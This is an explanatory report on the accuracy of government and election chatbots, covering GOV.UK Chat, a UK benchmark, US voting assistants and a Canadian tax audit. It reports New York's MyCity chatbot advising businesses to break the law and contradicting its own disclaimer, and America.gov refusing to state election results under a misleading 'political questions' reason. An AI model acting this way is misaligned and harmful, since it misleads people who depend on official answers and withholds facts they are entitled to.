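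The prepared answers are not always sound. The one for the employer who can't afford the refund states that the money usually takes three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" if the employer gives bank details, which makes little sense because 10 days is shorter than three weeks. The employer is also supposed to be under 18. A model that gave a clear and correct answer could lose marks for disagreeing with this reference. Three people reviewed a sample of question-and-answer pairs twice, and the researchers improved their instructions as a result, but the sample covered only 100 of the 22,066 pairs.

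A more basic problem is that the score can miss an omission. Recall depends on how many claims the reference supports, not on which facts they cover. Suppose a chatbot gives the pensioner four claims: there is an income limit, the limit is £35,000, people above it have to repay, and HMRC collects the money through the tax code. All four are supported and the reference has four facts, so the reply scores a perfect 1, even though it doesn't mention that total income counts, which is what the pensioner needed to know. The researchers chose F1@K partly to stop models from gaining marks by repeating one correct fact, but repetition would still raise the score under the published formula.

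There is also reason to doubt the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mean score of 0.87, which requires an average precision of at least 0.77 even if recall was always perfect. It also made an average of 16.6 more claims per reply than the reference had facts. If a reference had eight facts, the reply would have had about 25 claims, of which the judge accepted about 19. It is difficult to see how eight facts could support 19 different claims. Accepted claims would outnumber the facts in any reference with fewer than about 57 facts, and the prepared answers average only about 500 characters.

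The judge, a small model, seems to have accepted many claims that the reference did not contain, perhaps because they were true or sounded right. Repetition could also explain part of this, but that seems less likely. The researchers noticed that Claude's long replies repeated themselves, but their checkers found that the claims rarely overlapped after the replies were split. The researchers report that the judge agreed strongly with human markers on a sample, but they don't give an agreement rate. If the judge was as lenient as it seems from these figures, F1@K partly measures how plausible an answer looks, which is a poor guide to fabrication.

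Llama 3.1 8B, the model that judged the answers, was also one of the models tested. It came third on mean score and a larger Llama model came second, both ahead of ChatGPT 5.2. Majithia and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own answers. The Open Data Institute nonetheless uses the results to argue that smaller models often do as well as large ones at lower cost. This benchmark is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be right and would matter to a government choosing a supplier.

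The evidence for a long tail of bad answers holds despite these doubts. A lenient judge would miss bad answers, so it is unlikely to have created many of them, although faulty references may have. The models were current or recent at the start of 2026, but developers have since released better ones, and most chatbots can now look up the relevant page.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

GOV.UK Chat always works from the official pages. In its first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app.

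The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, so inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%. It credits its data scientists and better underlying models. It does not say whether both scores come from the same set, so part of the rise could be due to easier questions.

GDS counted an answer as accurate only if subject experts and automated tools found that it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. An answer that dealt correctly with two parts of a question but missed the third could therefore count as inaccurate. The 10% figure probably includes some answers that were useful to the people who asked, and it may include some that were dangerous.

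The assistant also answered 88% of in-scope questions. For the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, almost exactly half of the questions people asked. GDS doesn't explain whether the other half were out of scope or whether it reviewed only a sample. If they were out of scope, people got an answer far less than 88% of the time.

In a follow-up survey of app users from the pilots, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses GDS lists for the app study. With so few responses, the margin of error is about 13 or 14 percentage points either way. People may also find a wrong answer useful, because most people who ask about a rule don't already know it.

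Between the assistant's soft launch on 26 March 2026 and mid-May, over 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service reported that it performed at the same level as in the pilot, but gave no new figures. In February, a peer had asked the government about the assistant's accuracy. In the reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister mentioned user testing and "independent evaluation" but gave no error rate.

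### What 90% and 88% mean for 1,000 questions

If GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of 1,000 questions within its scope, and 90% of those answers are accurate, then 792 questions get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none. The 90% can't be a share of all 1,000 questions unless GDS counted some non-answers as accurate, because that would mean 900 accurate answers and the assistant gives only 880 answers in total.

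At these rates, the 15,000 questions from the first weeks would have produced about 1,300 inaccurate answers if all were in scope. That number would grow quickly if the assistant moved from the app to the whole of GOV.UK, even at the same error rate.

Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The scoring rule described earlier gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts points for a wrong answer. The table shows the scores under this rule for GOV.UK Chat and for a hypothetical, more cautious assistant that answers only 70% of questions but gets 97% of those right.

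| Per 1,000 questions | Accurate | Inaccurate | No answer | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat at its pilot rates | 792 | 88 | 120 | 704 | 0 |
| Cautious assistant (invented) | 679 | 21 | 300 | 658 | 490 |

With a penalty of 1, GOV.UK Chat does better, because it helps 113 more people. With a penalty of 9, its 88 inaccurate answers cancel out all 792 accurate ones, and it does no better than a program that never answers. That penalty is harsh, since many of the 88 would be merely incomplete, and few questions on GOV.UK carry a risk as great as a carer's debt. Still, the comparison shows that readers need the answer rate to judge an accuracy figure, since an assistant can nearly always raise its accuracy by not answering the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

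An average also doesn't show who gets the wrong answers. Suppose 800 of the 880 answered questions are simple, such as the cost of a passport, and the assistant gets 97% of them right. The other 80 involve unusual circumstances, and it gets only 20% of those right. That makes 776 + 16 = 792 accurate answers, which is 90% again. People in unusual circumstances, who most need help with the rules, would get wrong answers four times out of five. GDS reported the 90% figure "across all topics", so readers can't tell from it whether anything like this happens. Separate rates for tax, benefits and immigration would help, as would one for questions that involve more than one rule.

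The answer rate has a similar weakness, because it doesn't distinguish between good and bad refusals. The 12% of questions the assistant declined may include some it would have got wrong, where declining was right, and others that GOV.UK answered plainly, where the person had to go and find the answer. GDS's policy of giving partial answers is a further complication, because counting them as answers would raise the answer rate and might lower accuracy.

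### Voting rules in the United States

Voting questions are hard for chatbots to answer because the rules vary so much. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places depend on the state, county or even precinct, and change with each election. The United States has no single equivalent of GOV.UK for chatbots to draw on. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also warns of data voids, which are topics with so little authoritative information online that someone who wants to mislead chatbots can fill the gap. A wrong answer can also do irreversible harm, because a voter who misses the deadline can't vote in that election.

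Before the November 2026 midterms, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two kinds of AI search results. The researchers used the exact wording of popular searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Most of the answers were about candidates and policies, and some were about how to vote.

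*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample contained something outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Separating errors by their likely consequences would be just as useful for GOV.UK Chat, where a wrong office address and a wrong earnings limit may count the same.

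The services varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each service gave about the same number of answers, the other four must have been wrong or outdated in around 7% of theirs on average.

Claude's result is surprising for such a capable model. Gardner doesn't explain it, and plans to publish the full methodology in a final report in early November.

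The researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For the voting questions, 32% of Spanish replies were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Gardner doesn't give a separate error rate for Spanish, so it's unclear whether the chatbots were more careful in Spanish or just less useful.

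Language does not always make such a difference. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists in 18 countries tested four assistants in 14 languages and found that they routinely misrepresented the news in every language. But news stories are often available in many languages, while an American county may publish its voting rules mainly in English.

Other American tests on the same subject produced quite different results. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, describes a study published in September in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, more than double the rate in Gardner's sample. Much of the gap may come from counting incomplete answers, since an answer can leave out a registration deadline without stating anything false. The States United Democracy Center found that, of nearly 1,000 answers from autumn 2025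 and the following winter, fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website, which is a separate matter from whether the answers got the rules right.

The highest figure comes from a more difficult task. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write guides listing all the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. In more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to state the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate seat that was not up for election, and Claude told a Wyoming voter that local politicians were running for federal office. Such a guide involves dozens of facts that depend on one address, so it can go wrong in many more ways than an answer about a deadline. Sources were also a problem, as some chatbots cited websites with wrong information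 that AI had apparently helped to write.

According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October ChatGPT in the US was drawing on voting data that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. Some of the October answers may predate that connection, so ChatGPT's one-in-ten figure may already have been out of date when it was published.

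### How well people do

Many people would ring a helpline if they didn't ask an AI system, so an error rate of 10% or 14% is better compared with a helpline's than with perfect accuracy. Canada has unusually good evidence on how accurate helpline answers are. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, and asked its staff general questions that did not require access to anyone's records.

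| Subject | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

In the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, the auditors' calls lasted 50 minutes on average, and they spent more than half of that time waiting to reach someone. The report also found that accuracy made up less than 9% of the score the agency used to evaluate its staff. Kalai and colleagues found something similar in the tests developers use for language models. People also tend to give confident answers when their employer rewards things other than accuracy.

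The two columns show the effect of a strict standard. Under a rule like GDS's, an answer has to be both accurate and complete, so the staff's score on benefits could be no higher than 33%. Comparing GOV.UK Chat's 90% with the staff's 56% is, if anything, generous to the staff. But the callers' questions may have been harder, and the two countries have different tax systems.

The auditors also tried Charlie, the agency's own chatbot, which answered two of six questions accurately. Other public AI tools got five of six right, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). Six questions can't settle much, because a score of five is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. Charlie picked its replies from scripts that staff had written in advance, rather than generating them with a language model, though the agency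 was testing a version with generative AI, according to CFJC Today. A scripted chatbot can't make up a new sentence, but it can still be inaccurate, because it may give an outdated script or one that answers a different question.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The testers asked different questions and counted different things, so these results don't show that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than the voting chatbots, or that the Canadian tax staff are the least accurate of the three.

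| Test | Questions | What counts against an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majithia and colleagues | Written by a model from pages that answer them | Each claim the reference does not support | Median F1@K of 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Government Digital Service | Asked by people in a pilot | Falling short of any GOV.UK content standard | 90% accurate |
| Gardner | Popular searches about voting | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% faulty |
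| Schaul and Duncan | Full voter guides for one address each | No congressional district, among other faults | 48% lacked the district |
| Auditor General of Canada | General tax questions by phone | Inaccuracy, with completeness marked separately | 17% to 56% accurate |

The marking rule alone can change a chatbot's score enormously. For example, a chatbot might make ten claims in every reply and get one wrong, such as a deadline. If the nine correct claims cover everything in the reference, each reply has a precision of 0.9 and full recall, which gives an F1@K of 0.95. That is higher than the median score of nine of the 11 models in CitizenQuery-UK. Under GDS's rule, the same chatbot would be 0% accurate because every reply contains an error.

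An omission can have the opposite effect. The bare "No" about the heating payment contains no outdated figure, so it might pass a check for wrong facts, such as the one in the voting test. Canadian auditors might have called it accurate but incomplete if the pension was the caller's only income. It would probably fail under GDS's rule.

Results also depend on the day of the test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Some answers changed from one day to the next, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Asking each question only once would not distinguish a chatbot that always gets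 a rule wrong from one that gets it wrong every third day. Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency and openness about uncertainty, which a single error rate would not have separated.

To rank the systems fairly, researchers would need to ask each one the same questions several times in the same week and have the same people mark the answers under one rule. The Government Digital Service (GDS) states that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, which implies that it has made some kind of comparison. The claim is plausible, given that a trusted source improved the Japanese cancer chatbots' answers. But GDS gives no scores for the other assistants, so readers can't tell how large the advantage is.

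## What wrong answers do to people's trust in government

The harm done by wrong answers depends on how people use the assistant. In GOV.UK Chat's pilots, about one answer in ten was inaccurate. People who check every answer against the linked page lose only a little time to these errors, but people who act on every answer without checking are misled about one time in ten. People who ignore the assistant because they have read about a bad answer also miss the accurate ones.

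### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system or institution is competent and means well, while reliance is behaviour, such as sending back a heating payment because a chatbot said to. People can rely on something they don't trust, for instance because nobody answers the helpline, and they can trust an assistant but still check its answers.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, ran an experiment in which just over 5,000 UK adults used government web pages to answer questions about a rent dispute and a child with constipation. One group had only the pages, while four others also had a chatbot that the team had told to answer from those pages. Support for using AI to help citizens was 63% in the group without a chatbot and averaged 75% across the other four. Trust in AI generally was 56% and 63% respectively. But the groups with a chatbot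 were slightly less accurate and took longer.

BIT reviewed the conversations and found that inaccurate information from the chatbots had not caused the worse results. Only about 40% of people with a chatbot used it, and BIT suspects that it distracted them from a short, clear page. Attitudes improved while results got slightly worse, so a public body that measures only trust could mistake a harmful change for a success.

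A better aim is for people to rely on answers only as much as their accuracy justifies. Ideally, people would act on the right answers and reject the wrong ones, but they usually can't tell them apart. The next best thing is for them to apply the reasoning behind the correctness threshold themselves, by checking an answer before acting on it when an error would have serious consequences.

### Acting on a wrong answer

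An official name can make people less careful. In its first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, which invited 1,000 people, the Government Digital Service found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of "the credibility and duty of care associated with the GOV.UK brand". The service did not say how many users did this. One reader commented on the service's blog post about the pilot that this was a reason to keep AI chatbots off GOV.UK.

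A study from Singapore, *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), gives some idea of how much a government's name might add to people's trust. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in fact-checks from the Singapore government at 5.45 on average, from news outlets at 5.01 and from AI systems at 4.51. The study did not measure trust in an AI system run by the government, and people in countries with less trusted governments might rank the three sources differently.

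The best measurement of over-reliance comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a study of 125 caseworkers who advise on benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. The researchers made the questions hard by basing them on mistakes that government staff often make. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

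The table shows how often caseworkers correctly answered the 35 questions for which some of them saw a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of suggestions that would have to be right for the chatbot to do more good than harm.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
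| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, caseworkers got three-quarters of answers right without help, but fewer than a third after a wrong suggestion. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, because most answers were already right. If a chatbot is right a fraction *q* of the time, caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions is 85.4*q* + 29.7(1 − *q*) percent, so the chatbot must be right about 81% of the time to match their unaided accuracy of 75%. On hard questions, even a chatbot that was usually wrong would have helped, because caseworkers seldom knew the answer.

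The 81% is very rough because it is based on only four easy questions. It also assumes that people follow a poor chatbot as readily as a good one. That seems to be true here, as Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with better and worse chatbots. The correlation between the chatbots' actual accuracy and caseworkers' estimates of it was 0.04, which is practically zero.

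The caseworkers had been asked not to look anything up, so the experiment probably overstates the damage a wrong suggestion does when people have time to check. Members of the public might also behave differently. They know less about the rules, so they have fewer right answers to abandon, but they are also less likely to notice that a suggestion looks odd.

### Doubting a right answer

The same caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. When the chatbot's suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate, they got 76% of the answers right, though copying the chatbot would have given them at least 96%. On hard questions, they scored 65% with a chatbot that was never wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust, even though nobody had told these caseworkers about any scandal.

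Publicity about an error could deepen the loss of trust and extend it to systems that had nothing to do with the error. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Participants learned about a failure in a public service, caused by either an algorithm or a person, and were asked what it implied about another algorithm or person. They generalised the algorithm's failure more broadly than the person's.

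The researchers' explanation is that people see AI systems as all alike. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various humans and algorithms doing government work. Humans averaged 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86, a very large difference (1.7 standard deviations). People tend to think that members of a group they don't belong to resemble one another, so they tend to treat one member's failure as evidence about the rest. But agencies buy or build their systems separately, so a mistake by a tax chatbot may indicate very little about a health chatbot from another supplier.

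Longoni and colleagues also conclude that this reaction can make people less inclined to apply for public services. It would be a serious harm if someone entitled to a benefit gave up on it because of a news story about a different system. However, their examples are mostly of systems that make decisions, such as one in Michigan that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. A wrong answer about a passport fee may provoke a much weaker reaction. The studies also predate the public's experience with ChatGPT.

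People might instead blame the software and excuse the institution. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which consumers reacted less harshly to a company's harmful mistake when an algorithm had made it. This may not extend to governments. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that citizens did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

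IDM's *AI Chatbots Must Earn Citizen Trust* reports on a 2025 survey in ten countries by the consultancy Gartner, in which 25% of people who had used a government conversational assistant were unwilling or only slightly willing to do so again. The report doesn't give their reasons. Wrong answers may be one, but another may be that many government chatbots of the past decade were simple scripted systems that often couldn't help at all.

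### Trust in the government itself

Researchers have hardly measured how a chatbot's wrong answer affects trust in government, as distinct from trust in the chatbot. A direct test would show some people a correct answer from an official assistant and others a wrong one, reveal the error, and then ask both groups how much they trust the government. Existing experiments test only similar questions.

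Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK short descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but also made people feel they had less control. Trust and the sense of control both dropped sharply when the descriptions stressed that nobody could properly assess the system, that the government could no longer do without it, or that citizens could not challenge it. These drops occurred without people being told of any mistake, so an error might add to the damage, particularly if nobody could explain or correct it.

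Studies use the word "trust" for different measurements. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) asked citizens to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a single government reply added to their trust. Such ratings can detect the effect of one good or bad answer, but a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the citizen's view of the state has changed.

It is also unclear how closely people's trust in government is connected to their trust in its AI systems. *When citizens meet the chatbot*, which used survey experiments in Estonia, found no relationship between trust in government and people's intention to use its chatbots. Their intention depended on whether they found chatbots useful and trusted the technology. By contrast, the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study from Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in government.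 Estonians have used digital public services for decades, which may be why they judge chatbots separately from the government.

General polls can't show whether chatbots' wrong answers reduce trust in government. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, cites a survey in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, down from 33% a year earlier. So much else was happening in American politics that nobody could tell how much of that fall, if any, was due to a chatbot.

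People who get an official statistic from an AI assistant may also not know which institution to trust or blame because, as the OECD points out, they may never see who produced it. The OECD considers the effect on trust an open question, with no clear empirical answer so far. Plain language could make statistics more useful and so more trusted, or people could lose their reason to trust a number once it is separated from its publisher.

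If a chatbot gives a wrong inflation rate and names the Office for National Statistics as the source, readers may blame the office, even though it published the right one. The office also gets no credit when a chatbot gives the correct rate without naming it. Corrections may not reach readers. The OECD cites a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that statistical offices monitor how AI systems restate their figures, which would at least tell them when to issue a public correction.

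### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to explain the city's rules to business owners, promising "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot told users that employers could take their workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers.

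Earlier that month, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust" and that the government must not lose that trust "even one time". Mayor Eric Adams nevertheless kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. One of the mayor's advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time.

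The city replaced the page's note about occasional errors with a more prominent one that told visitors to double-check the answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. This was odd for a service meant to explain legal obligations to businesses. When The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot replied "Yes", which contradicted the new note.

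The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city then improved some answers, appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed scrapping it to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the running costs are unclear. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first report.

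The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, a project to put city services online. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had spent $100 million on MyCity as a whole and had managed it poorly.

Neither article identifies a business that broke the law because of the chatbot, or measures what New Yorkers thought of their government afterwards. The case does show how long a service can be known for a few bad answers. After the first report, readers went to the chatbot to collect more. Almost two years later, a member of Mamdani's transition team saw the coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had corrected some of the answers by then, but the corrections did not prevent the cut.

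### America.gov and the questions it stopped answering

America.gov, the US government's new assistant, drew criticism for withholding answers, whereas MyCity gave them when it should have held back. President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to find federal information and services. It uses Google's Gemini and Grok from Elon Musk's xAI.

Reporters immediately asked the America.gov assistant about subjects on which the president disputes the official record. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports its answer that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome". It also cited the constitutional limit of two elected terms and attributed recent warming largely to human emissions. The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When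 asked again about the 2020 election, the assistant replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same response about the president's impeachments and criminal convictions.

The change was partial and brief. On the morning of 30 September, the chatbot refused to answer Lotz's questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz, 2026). A colleague in Arkansas asked who had won in 2020 and got the electoral vote count, 306 to 232 for Joe Biden. Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that day. The chatbot also continued to contradict the president's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price data, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

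Nobody outside the government has established the cause. Fortune's headline for Weissert's report claims that the White House made the chatbot stop, but the report doesn't show who changed what. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the assistant's guardrails, but the agency did not immediately respond.

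Experts gave Lotz several possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that factual questions on charged subjects may be borderline cases of what the model treats as too political, so the response varies by chance. The two underlying models may also handle these questions differently, or some people may have received stored answers, which the site can reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for evaluating AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or the party wants.

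Chance and stored answers can explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, but they don't explain as well why refusals on several subjects first appeared during the launch event. A changed instruction would explain that timing better, and a switch from one model to the other might too. If someone did change an instruction, they could have been trying to censor the answers or simply to keep a new service out of the headlines.

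### What "I can't answer" tells the reader

Whatever the cause, the episode matters for any assistant that admits ignorance. If an assistant says "I can't answer" only when it lacks the information, people can infer from the reply that the official pages probably don't cover their question and that they should ask somewhere else. If it also says this when it could answer, they learn much less from the reply.

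Suppose an assistant declines 100 questions in a day, 90 because no official page has the answer and 10 because its search failed. A person who gets "I can't answer" can be 90% sure that no official page has the answer. Now suppose its operator also blocks 60 questions that official records do answer, and the assistant gives the same reply to those. It then declines 160 questions, and the chance that no official page has the answer falls to 56%. The assistant's other answers are the same as before, but people have reason to wonder what else is missing.

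Governments can have good reasons to keep an assistant away from party politics, and GOV.UK Chat's rules also cover political rhetoric. A refusal does less damage to trust if the assistant gives its real reason. America.gov told Lotz that it answered questions about "official information" and did not provide "political commentary, including election results". That reason fit poorly, because the result of a presidential election is official information, and the assistant had quoted it from federal sources the day before.

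A better refusal would state the rule and link to the record: "This service does not discuss elections. The National Archives publishes the electoral vote." If the government also published the list of blocked subjects, outsiders could see when it changed. Clear refusals will matter more when the next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, lets people complete applications and renewals. Someone told that the assistant can't help with a Medicare form needs to know whether the problem is the form, the search or a rule.

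### Who pays when official advice is wrong

In most cases, the person who followed the advice bears the consequences. MyCity's disclaimer told businesses not to rely on its answers, and LITRG warns that British taxpayers remain responsible for their tax even after using GOV.UK Chat. A disclaimer protects the public body better than the reader. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found only limited evidence that warnings work, and they add that warnings may also put people off correct answers.

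Private companies have less protection than governments. Before the MyCity story broke, Kim mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and said, "That can't happen to government." In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal had held the airline responsible for what its chatbot wrote and ordered it to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

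Claims against a government are harder because a court may be unwilling to let an official's mistake override the law. The leading American case involved a mistake much like giving a carer the wrong earnings limit. Charles Richmond, a retired navy worker on a disability pension, asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that the government cannot pay money that a statute does not authorise, whatever its staff have told someone.

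English law is somewhat more generous. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can sometimes hold the tax authority to what it told a taxpayer. But the statement must be clear and without relevant qualification, and the taxpayer must have disclosed all the relevant facts. A taxpayer who relied on a chatbot's answer would probably have trouble meeting both conditions. The answer comes with a warning that it may be wrong, and a pensioner who mentions only a pension has left out the relevant fact without knowing it is relevant.

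The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined this problem before ChatGPT, in their 2020 article *Automated Legal Guidance*. They studied online tools such as the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks a series of questions and then gives an answer. They found that these tools make complicated law look simple and that taxpayers generally can't rely on the answers if the authority later takes a different view. Professional advice offers more protection, so the risk falls mostly on people who can't afford an adviser.

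With a language model, people may also be unable to prove what they were told unless they have a screenshot or a stored record. An official web page is the same for everyone, and archives keep old versions, so when the guidance for carers turned out to be wrong, the British government could identify when it was wrong and review the cases. A chatbot writes a new answer each time. A lawyer who asked MyCity whether tenants could withhold rent over missing repairs got a firm "no". When The Markup then asked it the same question twice, in the same words, both replies were very different from the lawyer's.

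A government could carry more of this risk by keeping a copy of each answer for the user and promising not to charge penalties to anyone who described their situation honestly and followed the answer in good faith. The tax or overpaid benefit would still be due, but a carer would not be fined for following official advice. The promise would also give the public body a financial reason to reduce its errors.

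### What people would do without the assistant

Many people who ask an official assistant have no good alternative. A helpline may be slow and often wrong, as the Canadian audit showed. GOV.UK Chat answered within seconds in its pilots, and a chatbot is also available at night.

A chatbot's advantage over reading the page is less certain. GDS told a reader that it hadn't compared its first pilot with ordinary search or browsing because its existing measures of satisfaction weren't suitable. In BIT's experiment, people with a chatbot were slower, although BIT expects chatbots to help more with a difficult task such as working out eligibility for childcare support.

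The caseworkers' questions were a task of that kind. Those who saw chatbot suggestions got 70% of the answers right on average, against 49% for those who worked alone. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. But the suggestions saved almost no time, even though the caseworkers didn't have to type a question. The median answer took about 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

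A real system would probably do a little worse than the best of these. The chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. It answered 76% correctly on a sample of 89 that the researchers also rewrote as open questions, which are closer to what people ask.

People who find official pages hard to use have the most to gain from an assistant, because more questions are hard for them. If they would otherwise guess, or not apply at all, a fairly accurate assistant is a large improvement. But they are also the least able to recognise a bad answer, and they may have little money to cover a mistake. Gosciak and colleagues suggest dividing the work by how much is at stake. Staff might use a chatbot freely for minor questions, but perhaps not at all for those that decide whether a client is eligible. That would prevent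 some of the worst errors, but caseworkers would also lose help with some of the questions they most often get wrong on their own.

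## Getting a system to decline questions it cannot answer

An assistant should decline a question only when a wrong answer would probably do more harm than no answer, because nobody would use one that declined everything. To do this, the system has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that with a threshold. It can then answer, ask a clarifying question, give part of an answer or hand the person over to staff.

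### A carer's question

Suppose a carer asks, "I earn £220 a week. Can I get Carer's Allowance?" The limit for 2026/27 is £204 a week after certain deductions, which can include money paid to someone outside the family to provide care while the carer is at work. A carer who pays £30 a week for this would count as earning £190 and might qualify, so answering "no" based on the £220 alone could be wrong.

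The costs in this example are invented. A wrong "no" costs the carer £1,000 in unclaimed benefit, a referral costs £20 of an adviser's time, and a right answer costs nothing. If *p* is the chance that "no" is right, replying "no" costs £1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than £20 only when *p* is above 98%. The correctness threshold described earlier gives the same result. Compared with a referral, a right answer saves £20 and a wrong one loses £980, which is 49 times as much, so the penalty is 49.

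If a carer is thinking of applying, a wrong "yes" will waste perhaps £40 worth of their time, because staff will reject the application. "Yes" is therefore better than a referral whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the carer already receives the allowance and is considering an extra shift, a wrong "yes" could lead to months of overpayments and a large debt, so the system would need to be far more certain before saying "yes".

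The threshold for "no" also moves with the circumstances.

| Situation | Wrong "no" costs | Referral costs | "No" must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £1,000 | £20 | 98% |
| The helpline has a long queue | £1,000 | £100 | 90% |
| Advisers wrongly say "no" in 5% of cases | £1,000 | £20 + £50 | 93% |
| The carer would soon discover the mistake | £200 | £20 | 90% |

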